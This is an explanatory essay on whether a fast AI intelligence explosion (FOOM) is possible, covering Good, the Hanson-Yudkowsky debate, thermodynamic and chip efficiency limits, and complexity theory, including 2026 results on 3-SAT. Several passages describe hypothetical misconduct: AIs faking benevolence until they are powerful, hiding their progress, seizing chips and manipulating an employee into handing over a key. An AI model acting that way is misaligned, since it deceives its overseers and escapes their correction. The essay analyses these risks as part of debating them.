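# Is a fast AI intelligence explosion (FOOM) possible, and what does the answer mean for trusting AI?

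## What the FOOM claim says and how to test it

FOOM is a hypothetical event in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that, within days or months, it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond every person, company and government on Earth. Writers on AI also call it a hard takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines the alternative, a soft takeoff, as self-improvement over years or decades. The word "foom" is a sound effect, like "boom", and not an acronym. It comes from an argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. Hanson titled a 10 November post "AI Go Foom", and three weeks later Yudkowsky was using the phrase for his own position.

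Whether a FOOM is possible matters for trusting AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts a slow climb in ability, which gives people time to test systems slightly weaker than a human and act on what they find, with a sudden FOOM, which gives little warning. In a FOOM, an AI that behaved well while it was weak might within weeks become too strong for anyone to correct, and people would have only its past good behaviour to judge it by.

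### Good's argument

The idea is half a century older than the word "FOOM". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and Good described in 1959 using a machine to design a better one.

Good described a series of steps in an early essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. From there Good expected "explosive" progress, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever made, with major advances in medicine every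 month. He guessed the date would be 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

Good wrote the famous version in 1965, and Connolly, Althaus and Skipper reprint the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that quotations often drop that condition. For example, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit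 where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, ends the quotation just before it.

Good's premises show only that the first machine can design a better second machine. An explosion needs this step to repeat, and the premises leave open how large each gain is, how long each round takes and whether anyone else keeps up. The later debate is almost entirely about these questions.

### Yudkowsky's version and Hanson's

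In the posts that make up Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" rise in capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one AI would pull away from everything else, until it could quickly make advances that would take humanity decades. He imagined the AI developing molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

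Yudkowsky expected a break with the past because human knowledge has accumulated for thousands of years while the brain that produces it has hardly changed. Suppose an AI finds a better algorithm than the one it uses to store and retrieve its own memories. It can install the new algorithm in itself and bring a better mind to the next problem. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) concludes that such a loop should either peter out or go FOOM, because anything in between would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

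Most critics disputed that an intelligence explosion would be fast, but Hanson disputed that it would be local. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to burst out one day and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He thought minds, like cities, were too intricate for one brilliant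 redesign. On this view, improvements leak, rivals copy and trade them, and the whole economy speeds up together.

Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected fast change. In their debate, he guessed that an economy with machine intelligence would double in size every week to every month. Even monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about who would have the gains.

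People have also used "fast" to mean different lengths of time. Yudkowsky wrote near the end of the debate that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. The critique *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines FOOM as an AI going from one human's capability to a whole civilisation's in days or hours. Steven Byrnes, who defends a version of the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, allows "days, weeks, maybe months". An objection to a FOOM that takes hours may therefore not apply to one that takes months.

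### The vocabulary

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term very widely, even to loops in which people do almost all the work or the gains soon dwindle. It would cover, for example, engineers using an AI to find a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation that AI systems perform constantly, and then using that method to train the next AI. If the first round makes the system 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the loop can run for ever without the total gain passing about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky reserved the term for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, so the claim that recursive self-improvement has already begun can be true in the paper's sense without being true in his.

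An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make progress speed up. For example, a dozen competing companies might all use AI in their research and see the time they need for an equal advance fall from twelve months to six and then to three, without any company leaving the others behind. In a *FOOM*, one company pulls far ahead. Its AI might match its engineers in March and by May be able to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

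A *singleton* is a single decision-making power that no rival can check. FOOM is one way to get one. In 1962 Good described another, in which the first two great machines, one American and one Russian, meet at a summit conference and decide to join into a single machine. He thought there should eventually be only one machine, under United Nations control.

*Friendliness* means that an AI has aims that are good for people, not just that it has behaved well so far. Suppose two AI office assistants have both behaved well for a year, but one aims at its users' welfare while the other aims only to stay in service and does good work for that reason. Only the first is friendly. Friendliness also doesn't depend on how powerful an AI is. When Hanson used "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates all others, Yudkowsky objected that a mind stronger than any other can be perfectly Friendly if its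 final values are benevolent.

*AI paranoia* is the stance that no record of good behaviour is enough to trust an AI's aims. The label is rude, but the stance may be reasonable. MIRI's reasoning for it is that weak AIs with many different motives would all do better by faking benevolence until they were powerful. Ten more years of good behaviour from the two office assistants would not persuade someone who holds this view, because they would expect that record from both.

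### Five tests

The FOOM claim, together with the distrust that people build on it, comes apart into five smaller claims. Each can fail separately.

1. **There is room above human ability.** If the best possible machine were only a little better than a good research team, improvement would stop almost at once. The amount of room matters too. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* describes a supercomputer that begins to FOOM and hits a hard limit at 10^25 operations per second. Such a machine would fall far short of a god, and it might still take over every car, satellite and factory that can receive a transmission.
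2. **The loop sustains itself.** Each round of improvement has to make the next at least as productive, without ever more help from outside. Yudkowsky's comparison was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies away; at 1.0006 it grows. The series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent above fails this test.
3. **It runs in days or months.** A loop can sustain itself and still be slow, if every round has to wait for a long training run or a new chip factory. Ten rounds of six months take five years. Ten rounds of three days take one month.
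4. **The gains stay with one system.** The leader has to pull away faster than rivals can copy, buy or rediscover what it has. Take a lead of three months. If ability doubles every two years, that lead is worth about 9 per cent. If ability doubles every month, it is worth a factor of eight.
5. **These together justify distrust.** A FOOM could happen to an AI with good aims, and Yudkowsky's hoped-for outcome was exactly that. To get from FOOM to distrust one needs a further premise about what aims an AI is likely to have, and about how much its conduct while weak reveals of them.

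FOOM must pass all of the first four tests. If there is no room for improvement, or the loop does not sustain itself, no self-driven explosion occurs at any speed. AI may still speed up research, but the pace would keep depending on the supply of chips and people. If only the speed test fails, the intelligence explosion takes years, and one system might still end up ahead of the others. If only the fourth test fails, the result is Hanson's world, where change is very fast and many parties share in it. The fifth test is about trust, and failing it would not make FOOM less likely. Refuting FOOM would not settle whether to trust an AI either, because there can be other reasons for distrust.

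Multiplying the probabilities of the four requirements gives the chance of meeting them all only if each probability assumes that the earlier requirements have been met. For illustration, 90 per cent for room, 50 for the loop, 40 for speed and 40 for one system keeping the gains give a product of about 7 per cent. But 40 per cent is probably not the right figure for the last two once the earlier requirements have been met. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, recursive self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, so a world that meets the speed requirement is more likely to meet the last one. If the last two figures are 60 and 70 per cent instead, the product is about 19 per cent.

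Yudkowsky would have disliked requiring his claim to pass four tests, because he saw his case as a set of alternatives. Intelligence might rise steeply from chimpanzee to human brain design and keep rising beyond it, or an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware. Either might be enough for a hard takeoff. But any route that relies on self-improvement still has to pass all four tests. Byrnes describes a route that doesn't depend on the second. He expects someone to discover a new kind of AI that needs perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, meaning far better and faster than humans at working things out in essentially every field. That jump would be sharp and local but involve no self-improvement, so it wouldn't strictly be FOOM, though it would pose much the same problem. Byrnes says that most AI safety researchers regard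 the old scenario as somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified.

### Three senses of "possible"

Much of the argument over FOOM is between people who mean different things by "possible". FOOM is *possible in principle* if no law of physics or computation rules it out for any machine anyone could ever build. It is *possible with the hardware of the next few years* if the chips, power supplies and data centres that will exist around 2030 would be enough. It is *likely* if its probability is high after accounting for everything, including what people would do to stop it. Showing that FOOM is likely by 2030 would also show that it is possible in the other two senses, but the reverse is not true. For example, a proof that computers could in theory be a million times more efficient would not show what a company can do with the chips it has on order.

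The comments under *Hard Takeoff* contain a clear case of the slide from probability to possibility. Yudkowsky had claimed that a gentle takeoff would need an improbable coincidence, but also that nobody could calculate the trajectory. A commenter objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions is in no position to say that a FOOM might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky, still arguing about probability, answered that one can estimate the size of a small target without predicting exactly where an asteroid will go. A supporter then wrote that FOOM was the most important thing to consider even if the prediction was wrong, which defends taking the possibility seriously but doesn't address the objection about probability. The reply was that most of those present already agreed FOOM was possible, and that other outcomes needed planning for too. Suppose a strategy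 has a 1 per cent chance of rescuing humanity in a situation that is 90 per cent likely, but makes an otherwise survivable situation, 10 per cent likely, deadly. It adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival and takes away 10. Swapping the probabilities of the two situations would still leave it a bad strategy, but raising the chance of rescue to 50 per cent in the original case would make it a good one. Agreeing that FOOM is possible doesn't establish how likely each situation is or how likely the strategy is to work.

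## How much room physics leaves for better computing

Every computer turns electricity into heat, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for at least one common step in computing. The further the best machines are above that minimum, the more an AI could gain by redesigning its own hardware, though someone would still have to invent and build the better hardware.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states can't shrink overall. The surroundings have to gain what the computer loses, and they do so by taking in heat. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, gives the minimum as

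E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Physicists often measure such small energies in electronvolts (eV), and in that unit the limit is 0.018 eV. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures every second.

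The principle has experimental support, though the notebook entry calls it "somewhat disputed". *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports physicists' first measurement of the heat from erasing one bit. They used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead, and tracked the bead as it flipped from one to the other.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed for each erasure, but this doesn't help much because refrigeration also uses energy. At 30 kelvins, the minimum is a tenth of what it is at 300 kelvins. Even a perfect refrigerator would use nine times that smaller amount to pump the heat into a 300-kelvin room, so the total would be the same as without cooling.

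The limit applies only to erasing. If a computer adds two 8-bit numbers and discards the originals, sixteen bits go in and at most nine come out, so it loses seven or eight bits and must dissipate at least about 0.13 eV. If it keeps enough information to recover the originals from the answer, it has erased nothing, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for that step. Engineers call this *reversible computing*. But the leftover bits pile up, and the machine has to store them or run the calculation backwards to clear them. Both options take extra time or circuitry.

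### Is the brain already near the limit?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (late 2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature, because a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He also dismissed the idea that the brain's way of thinking could be anywhere near the most efficient one possible, because he thought evolution was too clumsy a designer for that.

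Jacob Cannell, a programmer who had studied neuroscience and graphics chips, attacked the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). His earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, explains why the number matters for FOOM. If the brain falls a million times short of the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after computers match the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a much shorter time. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it, leaving little for a hard takeoff.

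Cannell argued that Landauer's 0.018 eV is far too low for a working computer. His first reason was that heat causes random errors. By his figures, a bit held in place by 0.02 eV comes out wrong 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is 1 per cent, and errors become rare enough for reliable logic only at around 1 eV, about 56 times the Landauer minimum.

Moving bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell modelled a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumed that each tile uses the bit's energy again to pass it to the next. At 1 eV per tile, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which is close to what real chip wires use. Applying this model to all of the brain's nerve fibre, he estimated about 1 watt.

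Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, need a minimum of between 0.1 and 1 watt, roughly the same as the wiring. He treated each signal as roughly a multiplication, done by counting charged particles. The random error in such a count is about the square root of the count, so a precision of one part in 256, which is 8 bits, needs at least 256 × 256 particles, or about 65,000. Cannell estimated about 100,000 and pointed out that this matches the number of ions that cross the membrane at a typical synapse. On his account, synapses need the ions that Yudkowsky saw as waste to make their signals precise.

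### The reply from thermodynamics

The LessWrong author DaemonicSigil replied within days in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). The post distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy that is lost as heat. Even if a bit sits behind a 1 eV barrier, a sufficiently well-designed machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, because only kT ln 2 has to be lost.

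Moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum energy. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through empty space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. As for the synapses, physics doesn't require multiplying by counting ions. A digital circuit can represent two 8-bit numbers with sixteen bits, and erasing all sixteen needs at most 0.32 eV. DaemonicSigil estimated that Cannell's analog version needs about 6,000 eV.

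These two figures explain most of the disagreement. Suppose the brain spends 10 watts on 10^14 synaptic operations a second, the low end of Cannell's range. Each operation then uses about 620,000 eV. If the minimum is 6,000 eV, the brain uses about 100 times the energy it needs, or about 10 times if it performs 10^15 operations a second on the same power. If the minimum is 0.32 eV, the brain uses 200,000 to 2 million times the energy it needs, a range that includes Yudkowsky's half a million. Both comparisons use the same measurements of the brain but compare it with different machines.

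Cannell replied in the comments that ordinary computers do lose the whole bit energy every time. He accepted that reversible machines could do better, but doubted that they would ever be practical at room temperature, and said that hardly anyone was working on them besides the engineer Michael Frank and some graduate students. He eventually agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This matters because people treat an appeal to thermodynamics as close to a proof, while the claim that superconducting wires are impractical is an engineering forecast that better engineering might overturn.

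Other physicists also doubted that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its fibre, and he expected the neuron to be very far from the theoretical limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records a similar view, with the example of the nerve signal to kick a leg, which uses far more energy than its few bits would require.

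However, DaemonicSigil's machine is not easy to build. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) studied devices whose controls follow the same sequence forwards and backwards in time. In these devices, reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and the energy required grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They addressed this by driving the device with a sequence that differs in the two directions. Frank, whose work both sides cited, later explained that his figure of about 1 eV was for conventional designs that discard the signal energy. He added that more elaborate methods of erasing can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and the control machinery uses energy too.

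### The prize for checking Cannell's figures

A reader who admired the analysis in *Brain Efficiency* but couldn't tell whether it was right announced a prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Three months and more than a hundred detailed comments later, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named four winners, who got $150 each: DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil, spxtr, and Steven Byrnes, who defends a version of the FOOM scenario. Cannell contributed part of the money. The organiser, a self-described layman, was rewarding new and substantial technical arguments, so winning did not mean that experts had judged an argument correct.

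The most damaging arguments were about wires. Erdil suggested looking for an actual cable that uses less energy than Cannell's minimum, and one of the winning comments included the calculation for one. If 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, about 0.09 watts come out and the other 0.91 become heat. With ordinary thermal noise, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bits and by the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's minimum, even for low-reliability wiring with heavy error correction, was 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, more than 150 times as much.

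A coaxial cable is far too thick to go inside a chip, and the same comment accepted that real chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules, which it attributed to engineering constraints. Byrnes explained that the tile picture fails because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises everywhere at almost the same moment. No tile ever holds a different value from its neighbour, so no energy is spent on copying and erasing values along the wire.

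The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, ended it "much more skeptical" of them. The organiser now thought the tile model was probably wrong, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair, because Cannell had roughly the right figure for chip wires but presented it as a law of physics, and his derivation doesn't hold up.

### How much better can ordinary chips get?

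Cannell's narrower claim, about conventional computers, doesn't depend on the tile model. In *Brain Efficiency* he guessed that the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated the remaining room differently, by adding up the least energy a chip could use to switch its transistors and charge its wires, and lose through leaking current. (CMOS is the technology in nearly all computer chips, and this Erdil is the contest winner.)

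The estimate for transistors starts with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which some 30 switch in a typical operation. A realistic chip also needs control circuitry, so the estimate allows for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Each switch uses between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably and an ordinary design then releases the stored energy as heat. Wires are harder to improve because the energy they use depends on their capacitance, the amount of charge they take up at a given voltage, which has barely fallen per centimetre in one or two decades.

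The central estimate for the best possible conventional chip was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. This estimate is very uncertain, since the range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

The table puts the figures side by side. They are for different operations, so they show only the rough size of each gap.

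| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, thermodynamic minimum (DaemonicSigil) | 5 × 10^-20 | 18 |
| Reliable bit in a conventional computer (Cannell) | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 56 |
| 4-bit operation on the best possible conventional chip (Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-16 | 74,000 |
| 8-bit analog multiplication (Cannell) | 10^-15 | 330,000 |
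| 16-bit operation on a 2023 chip (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 52 million |
| Moving one bit across a 2023 chip (Ho and colleagues) | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |

Even the best conventional chip would stay tens of thousands of times above the Landauer minimum. Engineers could go further only with a different kind of machine, such as a reversible one, which Ho and colleagues left out of their estimate. Physics therefore leaves room for very large improvements in principle, but familiar technology could improve by perhaps a factor of 200, and most of that gain would be years away at the normal pace.

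### What a gigawatt buys

Even if Cannell was entirely right, and no machine could ever compute more efficiently than a brain, a 1-gigawatt data centre that matched the brain's efficiency could run 50 million brain-sized minds. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and 50 million times the power a brain uses.

Existing hardware is less efficient than that, but by Cannell's own figures it could still run a great many minds. He estimated that one 2021 graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 processors could hold the network and run 1,000 copies at once. If each processor and its cooling use 1 kilowatt, each copy uses 50 times as much power as a brain, and a gigawatt would run a million copies. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each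 copy would cost ten cents an hour.

More power can also make computation faster. Cannell calculated that brain-like hardware running a thousand times faster than a brain would need about 10 kilowatts and give off heat about as intensely as a graphics chip. A gigawatt would support 100,000 such minds, each doing almost three years of thinking in a day. Nobody could buy such hardware when he wrote, but his energy limits don't rule it out.

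A limit on computing per joule still allows a more intelligent system that uses more energy, a point often missed in this debate. The first commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another repeated a comparison from an earlier exchange: birds may fly further than jets on the same energy, but jets are faster and carry passengers. Evolution had to make a brain that runs on food and fits through a birth canal, while a company with a power station can use far more energy and build larger hardware. Cannell agreed that energy was not the main constraint on early human-level AI. He had never claimed that AI couldn't surpass people, and he still thought it dangerous for other reasons.

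More power might not produce much more useful thought, because a million copies of one mind might mostly repeat each other's work. But that would be a limit on organisation and research, and it would apply equally if chips used no energy.

### Why hardware still limits the speed

Efficiency limits matter more for how quickly an AI could improve. In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell argued against a specific scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code on ordinary chips and becomes vastly more capable within days. Rewriting the code doesn't change how much energy a transistor uses. If part of the gain has to come from better hardware, factories have to make that hardware first.

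The trend in chip efficiency gives a rough idea of the delay. At one doubling every 2.7 years, efficiency improves by about 7 per cent in three months. If an AI made the entire process run ten times faster, including design, testing and factory construction, efficiency would improve by about 90 per cent in three months and by a factor of 13 in a year. Better chips could therefore add a good deal to a takeoff that lasts a year or two, but very little to one that lasts a week.

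An AI could also use more chips of the same kind. One of Cannell's critics suggested this, along with using optical wiring or growing large blobs of brain tissue for computing. Cannell answered in 2023 that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was not yet making a million high-end processors a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. Output has grown a great deal since, but further growth still requires factories and power stations, which are slow to build. The critic thought Cannell was assuming his conclusion, since anyone who doubts that a superhuman AI could invent new technology will naturally doubt a fast takeoff. For the critic, the question was how fast such an AI could invent and build. Another commenter added that hardware and software are separate routes to a takeoff, so a strong argument against one leaves the other open.

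A hardware shortage need not stop the feedback loop of AI self-improvement. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), physical infrastructure can limit how much capability a developer deploys without directly changing whether improvements build on each other. While the developer waits for a new power station, for example, its AI could still find better ways to use the chips it already has.

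That leaves a FOOM that takes weeks with two main sources of gain: existing chips and better software. The AI could take over existing chips only once, so a system that starts with 1 per cent of the world's AI chips can gain at most a factor of 100 by seizing the rest, and only if nobody switches them off. Cannell thought software had limited room for improvement too, though he called that argument softer and less quantitative than his case about hardware. The Landauer limit does little to settle how much room software has, because a better algorithm can reach the same answer with fewer operations.

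## What computational complexity rules out

A FOOM on existing chips would have to come mostly from better software, and mathematics limits software too. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the minimum number of steps any program needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some critics of FOOM think the field's results already show that self-improvement would stall.

### The argument from hardness

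The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. A computer can check one assignment almost at once, but a brute-force search may have to try all 2^n of them. With 60 variables there are about 10^18 assignments, and each further variable doubles the number. If an AI made its computer a million times faster, a brute-force search could handle only about 80 variables in the time it used to take for 60.

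Engineers can rewrite many other problems as 3-SAT, including timetabling and circuit design. A computer can check a solution to any of these problems in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like n^2 or n^3, not 2^n, where n is the size of the problem. Problems with this property form the class NP, and those that a computer can also solve in polynomial time form the class P. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no program can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, however intelligent its author.

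For some easier tasks, the best methods are already close to a proven limit. A program that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison can at best halve the number of possible orderings. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 19 million, so an AI could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by at most about 2 per cent.

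Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, uses results like these to argue that fears about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, while complexity theory defines hardness rigorously and so is a more reliable guide to what AI can do. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this kind of argument but quotes a version of it from the writer Ramez Naam.

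Computational hardness could stop an AI from improving itself indefinitely. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its ability, and a team of ability 1 takes a year to design an AI of ability 2. That AI works twice as fast as the team, so in a year it can design a mind of ability 2.8. If each new mind also spends a year designing its successor, the next two reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. This limit depends on the assumptions that work grows with the square of ability and that each designer starts from scratch. No theorem about 3-SAT or sorting shows how the work of designing minds actually grows.

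A different limit holds no matter how much time a computer has. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". Someone could take a program, turn off its output, and make it print "yes" when it finishes. The checker's answer would then show whether the original program stops, which Turing proved impossible. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove a related result for self-improvement, that no general procedure can decide whether a modification makes a program better.

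### Benthall's reply to Bostrom

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) modelled an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance might grow too, because an AI will find the easy improvements first. If both grow linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no explosion. A steady rate can still be high. For example, an AI that gained one researcher's worth of ability every day would gain 365 researchers' worth in a year.

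Benthall then asked how far an AI could improve its own predictions, since nearly every other skill depends on prediction. He used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. An AI could apply the rule more accurately until it made no errors, and calculate faster up to the limit of its hardware. It would have no intelligent way to improve its prior, the beliefs it held before seeing any data. Better data would help, but the AI would have to get it from the outside world. He concluded that an AI would need new hardware and data to improve much, though he said the argument was not decisive.

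Benthall identifies limits but doesn't show that an AI would be near them. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to many interacting variables is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Real systems therefore only approximate it, and they may be far from the best possible approximation. His point about data is stronger. If a question needs a six-month drug trial, faster thinking may help an AI design a better trial, but it won't make the patients respond sooner.

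### Why worst cases may not matter

P ≠ NP would not rule out solving many instances of hard problems quickly. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe deterministic methods that solve every instance of a problem as instances grow without limit. An AI has to deal only with the instances it encounters. SAT solvers, programs for puzzles like 3-SAT, often solve large industrial problems quickly even though they fail on some much smaller ones.

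An approximate answer is also often enough. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard in standard simplified models, and some people took this to mean that computers would never make much progress on protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. It learned from proteins whose shapes biologists already knew, and it didn't have to fold every possible sequence.

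An AI and its human rivals face the same hard problems, so the AI only needs to be better at them than people are. A thousandfold speed-up adds only ten variables to what a brute-force search can handle in the same time, but it would let an AI do a year of a researcher's thinking in about nine hours. Complexity theorists ignore constant factors because they don't affect how a problem scales, but a speed-up this large could decide whether the AI outcompetes people.

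Gwern adds that small advantages can have large effects. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round of a game wins a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Some problems are hard even in ordinary cases, so these replies don't make hardness irrelevant. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Good encryption is hard to break for nearly every key. So an AI might be unable to predict next year's storms or break a well-designed cipher. But it could still persuade an employee to hand over the key, and nobody has proved how hard that is.

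### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) defines ETH as the claim that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time, where the O allows for any constant factor. The best methods of the time needed about 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n), which is far better than 2^n but still exponential. ETH meant that nobody could bring that 0.39 arbitrarily close to zero.

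It is false. The AI company OpenAI announced a refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October 2026, and its rival Anthropic published another a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. Anthropic also put the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both companies' algorithms even count the solutions, in time

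2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The improvement over brute force appears extremely slowly as the number of variables grows. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is n at 65,536 variables, so the formula gives no gain. The exponent falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why. Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into a set of linked tables and merges them in rounds. Each round divides the exponent by about 1.4 but squares the number of tables needed. Starting from two tables, ten rounds would divide the exponent by 32 but require 2^1024 tables.

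Majdoddin calculated how large a puzzle must be before this method beats the best older ones. For puzzles with as many conditions as variables, the threshold was about 2^420 conditions, or 10^126, after several improvements. For 3-SAT in general, it was around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's could beat the older methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a practical version would need a new idea. OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its better version is plain brute force on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions.

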